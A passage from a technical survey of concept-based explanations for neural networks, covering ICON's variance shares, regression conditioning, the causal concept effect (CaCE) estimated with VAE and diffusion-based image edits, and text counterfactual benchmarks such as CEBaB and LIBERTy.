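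A method that gave every artefact a low score would pass both tests, so the researchers also trained nine networks on data with the lens in 10 to 90 percent of the melanomas. The lens's contribution to accuracy rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points across these networks. The share of explained variance that ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose from about 0 percent in the clean network to 43 percent in the most affected one.

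The researchers treat the artefact's true importance to the clean network as zero because the network never trained on it, but they did not check this assumption. An unfamiliar shape in the picture can still affect a logit. Comparing the logits for the same moles with and without the lens would have shown whether the artefact did.

### Sex and binge drinking

*ICON decomposition* also applies the method to a case where the right answer is unknown. A network used brain scans to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who said they never do, with 60.0 percent accuracy. A probe gave high scores to sex, binge drinking itself and several health-related concepts, so it was unclear whether the network had detected a real sign of binge drinking in the brain. ICON assigned the largest share at the output to sex and essentially nothing to binge drinking beyond what sex accounted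 for.

This is plausible because sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23 in these data. With groups of roughly equal size, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the network. When the researchers retrained the network on people chosen so that sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. This shows that the scans contained little besides sex that a network of this kind could use. It is indirect evidence about the original network, because retraining produced a different one. Scoring the original network separately on men and on women would have tested it directly.

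### What the shares leave open

When two correlated concepts both affect a network's output, no calculation can determine which one the shared variance belongs to. ICON by convention assigns it to the stronger one. Suppose two concepts with a correlation of 0.6, each scaled to a variance of 1, enter a logit with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and the logit also has a variance of 1. ICON assigns 81 percent of the variance to the first concept and 16 percent to the second, although the network weights them almost equally. A small change that made the second concept the stronger one would roughly reverse the shares. The researchers chose this rule to avoid false alarms, but it can make ICON understate a real shortcut. The risk is greatest for a shortcut that closely follows the diagnosis, because the diagnosis is also on the list of concepts and ICON can assign the shared variance to it.

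Explained variance is also measured without intervening on the network, so a concept may account for much of the variation in a layer and have no effect on the output, like shape in the earlier coloured-shapes example. In the skin experiment, the lens accounted for part of the variance in the early layers of the clean network too, but later layers filtered it out. The researchers therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to the output and then confirming the result with a targeted test. Even at the output, a concept's share of the variance reflects only an association that the other listed concepts don't account for.

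### Remedies and their costs

An auditor can remove the correlation by choosing photographs so that grassland is equally common among the striped and the plain ones. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes zero, and the difference of means is $u$. This requires a grassland label on every photograph and enough examples of the rare combinations. If only 25 of 500 striped photographs were taken outside grassland, a fully balanced set has 25 photographs in each of its four groups, or 100 in all. The auditor could instead keep all 500 and give the rare ones 19 times the weight, but the direction would then depend heavily on chance features of those 25 photographs. Delzer and Bender found similar obstacles when they compared methods for repairing networks that had learned shortcuts. Labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible, an automated tool worked poorly when the rare groups were very small,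 and having too few rare examples made it hard to choose settings reliably.

Balancing the data is sometimes easy. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the dark borders in their skin images were mostly at the top, so they flipped the images at random, which made the classifiers behind the CAVs more accurate. But the available data can also make balancing impossible. In another study in *ICON decomposition*, a network estimated people's ages from brain scans, and the researchers wanted test groups in which employment status was unrelated to age. They couldn't assemble any because some age bands had nobody with a particular status; the youngest, for example, included no retirees.

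Mueller and colleagues generated sentences in which pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, were correlated to a chosen degree. Probes recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well beyond it. This result concerns detection, though, and even a small correlation adds a proportionate amount of the other concept to a difference-of-means direction.

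Fitting the direction within one class keeps the outcome from confounding it. To study surgical ink, an auditor can fit the direction using only harmless moles, some with ink and some without, so that signs of melanoma can't enter it. The method fails when the concept hardly varies within the class, as with stripes on zebras. The auditor must also check that the direction carries over to other classes. The direction from 2 to 3 often didn't carry over when the type of image changed.

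A relative CAV for stripes against dots can exclude the influence of grassland without grassland labels, provided the striped and dotted photographs both show animals on grassland. But if both patterns raise the zebra logit equally, the relative CAV will show no effect, even though stripes do raise the logit.

Conditioning uses regression to do what balancing does by selection. The auditor predicts the activations $a$ from both labels at once,

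$$a = c + \beta_s s + \beta_g g + \text{noise},$$

where $s$ and $g$ are 1 when stripes and grassland are present and 0 otherwise, and takes $\beta_s$ as the stripe direction. In the example, $\beta_s$ equals $u$ however the photographs are distributed, as long as stripes and grassland don't always go together. The method assumes that the two effects simply add up. It also becomes imprecise as the correlation $r$ between the labels grows, because the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/(1-r^2)$. That factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.95. With many labels at once, the need for data is severe. In the simulation with 100 concepts, ICON's closest competitor, which credits each concept only with the variance that no other concept can explain, needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy that ICON reached with about 250.

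The same idea can be applied to the network's output. In the study of brain age, a probe ranked employment status highest after age, while ICON attributed 77 percent of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1 percent to all the other concepts together. For eight concepts that one method or the other ranked high, the researchers tested whether the prediction still depended on each, given age and the other seven. It did for three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

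Erogullari and colleagues instead computed all the directions together and penalised those that were not perpendicular. They inserted a timestamp into 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the rest, so that a network would learn it as a sign of blond hair, and often added a white box alongside it. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations made the network clearly worse on clean photographs, whereas removing the perpendicular version left it accurate on both clean photographs and those with a timestamp. However, some perpendicular directions detect their own concept less well, and a very heavy penalty produces directions that are perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. A network also may not represent correlated concepts at right angles, and perpendicular directions can still be contaminated. If the contaminated directions are (1, 0.5) and (0.5,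 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but so are (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the first of these is as contaminated as before.

### Concepts that no adjustment can separate

If stripes and grassland always occur together in the auditing dataset, the activations change by $u + v$ in every photograph that has them, where $u$ is the change due to stripes and $v$ is the change due to grassland. Any two vectors with that sum fit the data equally well, so no regression, penalty or weighting can recover $u$.

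An adjustment for correlated concepts can easily seem to succeed when it has not. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B on 750 problems from three published collections, one each for deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. They then subtracted from the activations everything they could predict linearly from the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the problems.

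The conclusion doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning came from a single collection. Subtracting each collection's average activations therefore also subtracts the average for each type of reasoning, so a linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may have removed genuine information. They also tried steering the model from one type towards another and found that random directions worked about as well, but they used at most 15 problems. Their advice to fit a second probe that predicts the collection is sound. If it is as accurate as the first, we cannot tell from the data whether the first probe detects the type of reasoning or the collection. Probing for kinds of reasoning within one collection, which they suggest for future work, would avoid the problem.

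An unmeasured concept causes the same problem but is harder to notice. If the auditor labels stripes and grassland but not body shape, $\beta_s$ still includes the effect of body shape, to the extent that horse-shaped bodies go with stripes among photographs with the same background, and the regression doesn't reveal this. ICON's unexplained share gives a partial warning, but it doesn't identify which concepts are missing, and it also includes anything the network represents nonlinearly. In the skin classifiers, the unexplained share was about 80 percent or more in every hidden layer.

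The auditor needs examples in which the two concepts differ. Mueller and colleagues note that a few are enough in theory. If no existing collection contains any, the auditor has to make them by changing one concept in the input and leaving the other alone, as in the coloured-bars experiment in the next section.

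## Changing the concept in the input and measuring the causal concept effect

Even if stripes and grassland occur together in every photograph, an auditor can paint out a zebra's stripes, leave the grass alone, and run the network again. This test requires only the network's outputs, so it works even when the auditor can't see the activations. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a measure, the *causal concept effect*, and compared it with measures that rely on correlation.

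### Setting a concept and observing it

Goyal and colleagues describe how an image arises with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I).$$

Each $C_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if absent. The function $h$ determines which concepts occur together, given the chance factors $\epsilon_C$. The process $g$ then produces the image $I$ from the concepts and other chance factors $\epsilon_I$, such as the camera angle. The network $f$ receives only the image, so a concept can affect the output only through the image. The process $g$ may cover everything involved in photographing a street scene, or just pasting a car onto a picture.

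The *do-operator* represents an intervention in this model. Under $do(C_0 = 1)$, $h$ draws all the concepts as before, the intervention overwrites $C_0$ with 1, and $g$ produces the image from the altered list. If $C_0$ stands for stripes, every image now has stripes, and grassland is as common as it was before. CaCE compares the average outputs under the two interventions:

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = E[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

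Without the do-operator, the same difference is

$$E[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1] - E[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0].$$

This conditional difference compares images that have stripes with images that don't, so it includes the effect of any grassland that appears with the stripes.

In CaCE's causal model, the concept comes before the image. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this with an approach in which the image determines concept scores and those scores determine the output. That approach trains a new model with the concept scores as a layer, so the results describe that new model. CaCE applies to the original network, but it doesn't show how the network represents the concept.

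### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues drew images that each contained one red or green bar, and trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Because they controlled the drawing, they could change a bar's colour while keeping its position and width, and compute the true causal concept effect (CaCE) by averaging the change in the network's output.

In one dataset, 60 percent of the horizontal bars and 40 percent of the vertical bars were red. The true effect of colour was 0.00, but the conditional difference was 0.21 and the TCAV score was 0.76. When these shares were 99 and 1 percent, the true effect was 0.58 and both other measures were 1.00.

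A network that ignores colour would show nearly the same conditional differences as those observed. Suppose a network judges orientation perfectly, giving "horizontal" a probability of 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, whatever the colour. If the two orientations are equally common, 60 percent of the first dataset's red bars and 40 percent of its green bars are horizontal. The conditional difference is then 0.20, almost exactly the observed value. For the second dataset, the difference would be 0.98, so the observed 1.00 is hardly evidence that colour matters, even though colour did matter in that dataset.

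The network also did not use colour until colour was very strongly correlated with bar orientation. When 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical bars were red, the true effect was still zero. At 98 and 2 percent, it was 0.47. A few exceptions in the training data were apparently enough for the network to learn to ignore the shortcut.

We can't compare the size of the TCAV score of 0.76 with an effect of 0.00 or 0.58, because a neutral TCAV score is 0.5, not 0. Goyal and colleagues also report a TCAV importance of zero for colour in a balanced dataset. An ordinary TCAV score of zero would mean that no image had a positive derivative.

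In the dataset with shares of 90 and 10 percent, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues write that the correlation between colour and orientation "probably" distorted the score. This is plausible, as with the red triangles, but they did not test it. They could have done so by fitting the direction to equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars of each colour.

Alternatively, the network may have responded slightly to colour. TCAV uses the logit, while CaCE here uses the probability. If red raised the logit for "horizontal" from 9 to 10 relative to the alternative, the probability would rise by less than 0.0001 and the effect would round to 0.00. Every derivative could still be positive, in which case a TCAV score of 1 would be correct. Comparing the logits for the same pairs of bars would show whether colour affected them.

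### Two ways to estimate the effect with a generator

For most photographs, nobody can rerun the process that produced them, so Goyal and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) to imitate it. A VAE's encoder network converts an image into a probability distribution over short vectors $z$, and its decoder network converts a vector drawn from that distribution back into an image. In the version they used, both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels, so that $z$ ideally contains everything about the image except what the labels give.

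Their first estimator uses only the decoder. It draws a random $z$, fixes the class label, and produces one image with the concept switched on and one with it off. The estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output over many pairs.

The second estimator starts from a real image. The encoder infers $z$ from the image, the decoder generates a version with the concept label flipped, and the estimator compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. In one example, a classifier gave "woman" a probability of 0.88 for a photograph of a person in glasses and 0.40 for the generated version without glasses, so the estimated effect of glasses was 0.48. The researchers had trained this classifier on data in which 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. Unlike the decoder-only method, this estimator can measure the effect on a chosen set of images, such as those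 the classifier gets wrong.

### Digits, scenes and faces

Goyal and colleagues tested both estimators on the bars and on three other kinds of image. For scenes, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and place. They chose these easily confused classes because the networks tended to ignore the object when the classes were easier to tell apart. For faces, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured the effect of blonde hair on networks that classify people as men or women.

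The second column of the table gives the share of images with the concept in each of the two classes.

| Images | Shares (%) | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
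| Scenes | 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 99 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Blonde hair | 60 / 40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99 / 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 99 / 50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The decoder-only estimates are within about 0.06 of the reference in every row. The encoder-based estimates are often far too low for bars and scenes. With shares of 99 and 1 percent, they are about half the true effect, as if only half of the edits had worked. For bars with shares of 99 and 50 percent, the estimate is 0.04, but the true effect is 0.39, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the network does not rely on colour.

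Goyal and colleagues don't explain the underestimation. One likely cause is that the inferred $z$ still contains the original colour. If the original is red and the label is changed to green, the decoder receives conflicting information and may change the colour only partly. The decoder-only method avoids this conflict because its $z$ is random and doesn't come from any particular image.

For the coloured digits, the researchers gave each digit a typical colour and varied how closely the images matched it. They measured the average absolute change in the probabilities of the ten digits when the colour changed. This average can be at most 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten values by 1. The true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the colours became more variable. Both estimators were within 0.005 of the true effect at all seven levels of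 variability, while the conditional difference was 0.06 to 0.07 too high.

All 14 VAE estimates for the digits were slightly too high. This may be because they average absolute values, so any disturbance to the image adds to the estimate, whereas some disturbances would cancel in a signed average.

The reference values for blonde hair are less certain than the others. Nobody can rerun the process that produced a celebrity's photograph, so Goyal and colleagues used a second generator, StarGAN, to change the hair and treated its results as approximately true. The encoder-based estimates closely match StarGAN's, but the two generators could share an error. A generator that made faces more feminine whenever it made the hair blonde would exaggerate the estimated effect of hair on a classifier of men and women. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026)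 describes this problem in some fast editing methods, which change hair colour and gender together.

### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator. The first uses the class label as the concept. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on a good digit classifier, so a small estimate means that the generator is too weak. The second adds a dummy concept, assigned to images by coin toss, which should have almost no effect. On the coloured digits, the class label had an average effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the dummy concept had an effect of 0.003.

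They warn that an estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, though failing one suggests that it is badly wrong. The dummy concept is a particularly easy test because it isn't correlated with anything. A generator that adds grassland whenever it adds stripes would still pass, because changing the dummy label wouldn't make it add anything. The researchers report these checks only for the digits, where the estimates were already accurate, and not for the bars, where the encoder-based method failed.

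A harder check would use a concept that correlates with the class but that the network is known to ignore. For blonde hair, the auditor could train a classifier on data in which hair colour is unrelated to sex, then estimate the effect of hair colour with the generator trained on the biased data. A large estimate would suggest that the generator changes more than the hair.

### Which change, and to which images

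CaCE depends on how the concept is changed in the input. In the bathroom experiment, Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of one cut-out object at one size and position. A larger object in the middle of the picture might have a different effect.

The measured effect also depends on which images the auditor averages over. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, used a diffusion model to edit street scenes and scored them with a network that predicts how safe people would find a street, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average change in score was +0.74 in Santiago and −0.14 in Abuja. Some of this gap may come from differences in the mix of edits, since some scenes had litter removed, for example, while others had crossings repainted or greenery added.

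Some concepts can't change alone. A bar can't become green and stay red, so Goyal and colleagues compare pairs of values when concepts exclude each other. Similarly, a zebra without stripes must have some other coat. A white coat and a brown coat may produce different zebra logits, in which case the effect of stripes depends on which replacement the auditor chooses.

When one concept causes another, an auditor must choose whether editing the first should also change the second. In CaCE, the intervention overwrites one concept and keeps the others at the values $h$ gave them. But patients with more fluid around the lungs, known as pleural effusion, are often less mobile, so they are more likely to have their X-ray taken lying down. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to edit the effusion, one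 that keeps the X-ray view fixed and one that lets it change as the paper's causal model predicts. When the view was allowed to change, it did so in 307 of 1,500 cases. An auditor should keep the view fixed to find out whether a classifier uses the visible fluid, and let it change to predict how the classifier's output would differ if the patient had no effusion.

A concept effect estimated with a causal model depends on that model's assumptions. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain face classifiers using an explicit causal model of the concepts, and stress that readers must interpret each explanation within the assumptions that produced it. For example, the effect they attribute to makeup depends on how they assume makeup relates to the other concepts.

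### Effects that cancel

Because CaCE is an average, it can be zero for a concept that affects the output for every image. If stripes raise the probability of "zebra" by 0.3 in half of the images and lower it by 0.3 in the other half, the CaCE is zero. Among the 177 edits that Tang and Law retained, the average change in the safety score was +0.37, but individual changes ranged from −3.6 to +3.8. An auditor should therefore report the spread of the effects as well as their average.

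Opposite effects can also cancel within one image as a change becomes stronger. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of hair that turns from brown to grey to white. A network that estimates age might give a higher age for grey hair, then a lower one for white hair, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would miss the effect of grey.

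Penzel and Denzler change the concept in the input in many small steps and average the absolute rate at which the output changes. With two steps, this average equals the absolute difference between the two outputs, which is the effect for one image without its sign. Random fluctuations also increase an average of absolute values, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the steps many times and check whether the original order gives a more extreme result than the shuffled orders.

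One test of the method used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. The first was trained only on dark cats and light dogs, the second only on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on unbiased data. When the fur in a picture of a dog was darkened, both biased networks changed their answer at some point, and the unbiased one didn't. Darkening the background changed none of the answers.

The scores alone would not have identified the biased networks in this example, but plotting the output at each step did. The unbiased network scored 0.0099 for fur colour, close to the biased networks' 0.0109 and 0.0110. The effect of the background was also statistically significant in all three networks, even where its score was only 0.00006.

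### When the generator changes more than the concept

The same correlations that distort a probe's results can also distort a generator's. Goyal and colleagues train the VAE on the classifier's own training data, so if bicycles usually appear with cars there, the VAE may add a car whenever it generates a bicycle. The estimate for bicycles will then include the effect of cars, which is the error that CaCE was meant to avoid. Reddy (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, notes that generating counterfactual images becomes harder as the confounding increases, so the generator is least reliable when confounding is strong, which is also when an auditor most needs it.

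Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels alone, however many there are, don't determine what an image would have looked like with one feature changed. Even knowing the causal relationships between the features doesn't guarantee a correct edit. They instead propose approximate edits that preserve the features the user cares about.

Most recent editing methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. To edit a real photograph, they run these steps in reverse to find noise that would reproduce the photograph, then change a label and generate the image again. The change is often too weak, so researchers strengthen it with *guidance*, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the labels.

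Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that standard guidance exaggerates all labels, including those that should stay the same. Making a face less masculine also made it smile more. Increasing breast density in a mammogram added circular skin markers, so a cancer classifier might seem to respond to density when it was responding to the markers.

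Their remedy is to apply strong guidance only to the labels that should change. To measure unintended changes, they compared how well a separate classifier detected the other attributes in edits with and without extra guidance. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the classifier's AUC for the other attributes rose by 10.7 points with standard guidance and by 0.6 with theirs. But the method requires labels for the attributes that must stay the same, so it doesn't directly prevent changes to unlabelled ones.

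An edit that appears confined to one region can still change attributes it wasn't meant to change. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) notes that edits to a face may also change the person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar, so it presents its results as differences under one editing procedure rather than a strict causal breakdown. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) measures how much of each change falls inside the intended region. This check can detect a new car next to a bicycle, but not an unintended change within the region, such as a more feminine face when the face is the region to be edited.

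### Audits with diffusion models

Xing and colleagues used a related kind of generator to test classifiers for pleural effusion. They trained the classifiers on ten versions of a chest X-ray dataset, which differed in how strongly the X-ray view was associated with effusion. They then changed the view in each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

The answer changed for 11 percent of the images at the weakest association and 47 percent at the strongest. Across the same ten classifiers, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary test scores were a much weaker warning sign. The same generator made all the edits, so its flaws are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Small rotations, flips and colour changes to the original images, which did not change the view, caused no comparable increase.

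The 11 percent is harder to interpret. Effusion was present in 17.9 percent of the images from one view and 9.9 percent from the other, although Xing and colleagues describe this dataset as unbiased. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect real reliance on the view, while others may come from edits that altered the effusion itself. After the view edits, a separate classifier's effusion reading matched the original label in only 72.6 percent of images, compared with 82.7 percent after edits to the patient's age. That classifier also makes mistakes on real images, so these figures don't measure the share of faulty edits, but they suggest that changing the view disturbed the effusion more than changing the age did.

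Xing and colleagues also tested whether the inferred noise still contained the labels, a problem that may have affected Goyal and colleagues' encoder. In one version of their generator, a linear probe could read the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.967. A probe suits this test because the question is whether the information is present. The generator could still change the view very reliably, so this leftover information doesn't necessarily stop an edit from working.

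Including images with the view changed in the training data greatly reduced the classifier's use of the shortcut. At the strongest association, the share of changed answers fell from 59 to 12 percent, while the AUC on real images hardly changed. The researchers used separately trained versions of the generator for training and testing, so that a classifier could not do well on the test merely by learning patterns specific to one generator.

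It isn't always clear whether the edit or the classifier failed. *PRISM* (2025) describes a diffusion model that removes medical devices from chest X-rays. The original classifier still detected devices in the edited images. The paper attributes this to the correlation between devices and effusion in the classifier's training data. On this account, the effusion leads the classifier to predict a device. But the edit may also have left faint traces of the device. A classifier retrained with edited images classified them correctly, but this doesn't rule out traces, because it could have learned to recognise the marks of editing.

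How often an edit seems to work also depends on the judge. Xing and colleagues used six classifiers to check whether the same edits had changed the effusion, and the success rate ranged from 32 to 47 percent across them. Tang and Law had a language model inspect every edited street scene, and it accepted 177 of 250. Only 30 percent of the attempts to repair lighting passed. Discarding failed edits makes the remaining ones more credible, but the average then covers only the scenes the editor could change successfully.

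### Edited images that resemble no real ones

A network may respond to the marks an edit leaves, such as blur or an unnatural edge, rather than to the change in the concept. This can happen even when the edit looks realistic, because networks can respond to details that people don't notice. Tang and Law point out that nobody had validated their safety network on edited images, so they use its scores to choose scenes for a later study with human judges.

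The auditor can reduce the error caused by the generator's marks by passing each image through the generator twice, once with the concept changed and once with every label unchanged. Both versions then have similar marks, so the difference between them reflects the concept more closely. The decoder-only estimator works this way because both of its images come from the decoder, while the encoder-based estimator compares a generated image with a real one. The rotations and colour changes that Xing and colleagues used as a control are less suitable here because they don't leave a generator's marks.

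Some concepts can be changed in the input without a generator. Penzel and Denzler tested whether skin-cancer classifiers used coloured patches as a shortcut, since the patches appear next to many harmless moles in a public collection. They cut patches out of real photographs and blended them into pictures of melanomas. This changed the answer from melanoma to harmless in a classifier trained on data where half of the harmless moles had patches. Its sensitivity score was 0.00531, about nine times that of the same type of network trained without patches.

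Researchers have also changed an object's orientation by photographing toy animals on a turntable. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, matched the toys with the correct animal best when they stood sideways to the camera. An auditor can directly inspect a rotated toy or a patch pasted into a skin image, and neither carries over correlations from an image generator's training data. A pasted patch can leave unnatural edges, so the auditor should also paste in a piece of ordinary skin of the same size and shape and compare the results.

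## Checking explanation methods against known effects in text

A person or a language model can write two versions of a restaurant review, one praising the waiter and one complaining about him, with nearly the same wording otherwise. Neither version will have the smudges that editing can leave in a photograph. The difference between a network's outputs for the two versions is the effect of the change, so researchers can check whether TCAV, or any other explanation method, predicts that effect correctly.

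### The effect on a single text

The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE) is the change in a network's output for one input when one concept takes a new value and everything else behind the input stays the same. Suppose a text $x$ came about under circumstances $\varepsilon$, such as the writer's habits and the occasion. Changing concept $C$ to the value $c'$ has the effect

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c') = E[f(X) \mid do(C = c'), \varepsilon] - f(x).$$

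Averaging such effects over many texts gives the causal concept effect (CaCE) from the previous section. The output $f(x)$ here is a list of probabilities, one per label, so each effect is also a list. If a review gets probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for negative, neutral and positive, and the version with a friendly waiter gets (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the effect is (−0.4, 0, +0.4).

### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

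In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) measured such effects with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They paid people to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. Each of these concepts could be positive, negative or not mentioned. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99 percent of the edits.

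The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. Changing the service raised the prediction by 1.42 stars but people's ratings by only 0.98, so the network gave service more weight than people did.

They compared each method's estimates with the measured effects using three measures of error. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, compares only the directions of the estimated and measured effect vectors. The size error compares only their lengths, and the Euclidean distance reflects both direction and length.

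The simple baseline was *matching*, which estimates an effect without editing anything. If a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, the analyst can estimate the effect of good service by finding another real review that praises the food, the ambiance and the service and doesn't mention noise. The estimate is the network's output for that review minus its output for the original. The match may be about pizza and twice as long, so a single estimate is noisy, and any unlabelled feature that correlates with good service will bias the average.

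| Method (BERT, five star ratings) | Cosine | Euclidean | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Regression on the concept labels | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Conditional difference | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Erasure (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

No method clearly beat matching, and TCAV did no better than random guesses at predicting the direction of an effect. But Abraham and colleagues had adapted TCAV. An ordinary TCAV score describes a whole class, so they used the directional derivatives for each review and squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1. They also fitted each CAV to separate reviews that mention a concept from reviews that don't, so the food direction represents whether a review mentions the food, not whether the reviewer liked it. Edits that make the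 food sound better or worse have opposite effects on the rating, and the method received no information about the direction of the edit.

The sizes aren't comparable either, because a derivative is a rate and an edit moves the activations by some unknown distance. A method that always predicted no effect would have identical Euclidean and size errors. TCAV's were 0.82 and 0.78, so its estimates were probably close to zero. Its errors fell to 0.31 and 0.30 when the network had only two labels to choose from, but this may only be because most of the effects were small. A fairer test would fit the CAV to distinguish good food from bad food and check whether the derivative has the right sign.

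Matching had the advantage of using the concept's new value and predicted labels for all the other concepts. The reference effects are also somewhat noisy. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and people's ratings of the two edited reviews mostly differed by at most one star.

### Edits by a language model

A language model can also make the edits. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to change one concept in the same reviews and hold the others fixed. The error, averaged over the three distances and five networks, was 0.30 when the prompt included examples, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.52 for their best trained matching method. Averaging each estimate over ten edits or ten matches lowered these errors to 0.28, 0.49 and 0.46.

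Gat and colleagues also proposed *order-faithfulness*, a weaker requirement than accuracy. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, but they assume that the approximations give the right prediction on average, which may not be true of actual edits.

### Texts written from a known causal graph

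Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a human edit is only a guess at how the text would have read. They instead wrote the rules that generate the texts. Each of their three datasets has a structural causal model, with a graph showing which concepts influence which others and equations that include random terms.

| Dataset | Text | What the network predicts | Pairs of texts |
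|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | None, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 |

To make a text, the researchers draw concept values, a persona and a template taken from the structure of real posts or statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses these to write about 300 words. To make the counterfactual, they keep the persona, the template and every random term, set one concept to a new value, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice because it could otherwise change the story for reasons unrelated to the changed concept.

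### Total effects and effects with the other concepts held fixed

Recomputing the dependent concepts changes the question. In the CV dataset, the equations for education and experience are

$$\text{education} = 0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \text{chance}, \qquad \text{experience} = 0.5\,\text{age} + 0.3\,\text{education} + \text{chance},$$

with each result rounded to the nearest level. Take a Hispanic woman aged 38, whom the dataset codes as race 1, age 1 and gender 0. If the chance term for education is 0.35, she gets 1.15, which rounds to level 1, a bachelor's degree. With a chance term of 0.5 for experience, she gets 1.3, or level 1, which means 6 to 10 years.

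Changing gender to 1, for a man, makes education 1.55, which rounds to level 2, a master's degree. Experience becomes 1.6, which also rounds to level 2, or 11 to 25 years. In this example, the remaining concepts stay the same, and a network recommends applicants with a probability of 0.2, plus 0.10 for each level of education, 0.15 for each level of experience and 0.05 for being a man.

| CV | Education | Experience | Probability |
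|---|---|---|---|
| Original, a woman | Bachelor's | 6–10 years | 0.45 |
| A man, other concepts held fixed | Bachelor's | 6–10 years | 0.50 |
| A man, with the change passed through the graph | Master's | 11–25 years | 0.75 |

The *total effect* of gender is 0.30, but its effect with the other concepts held fixed is 0.05. If the network gave men no bonus, the two effects would be 0.25 and 0. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would wrongly conclude that the network uses gender.

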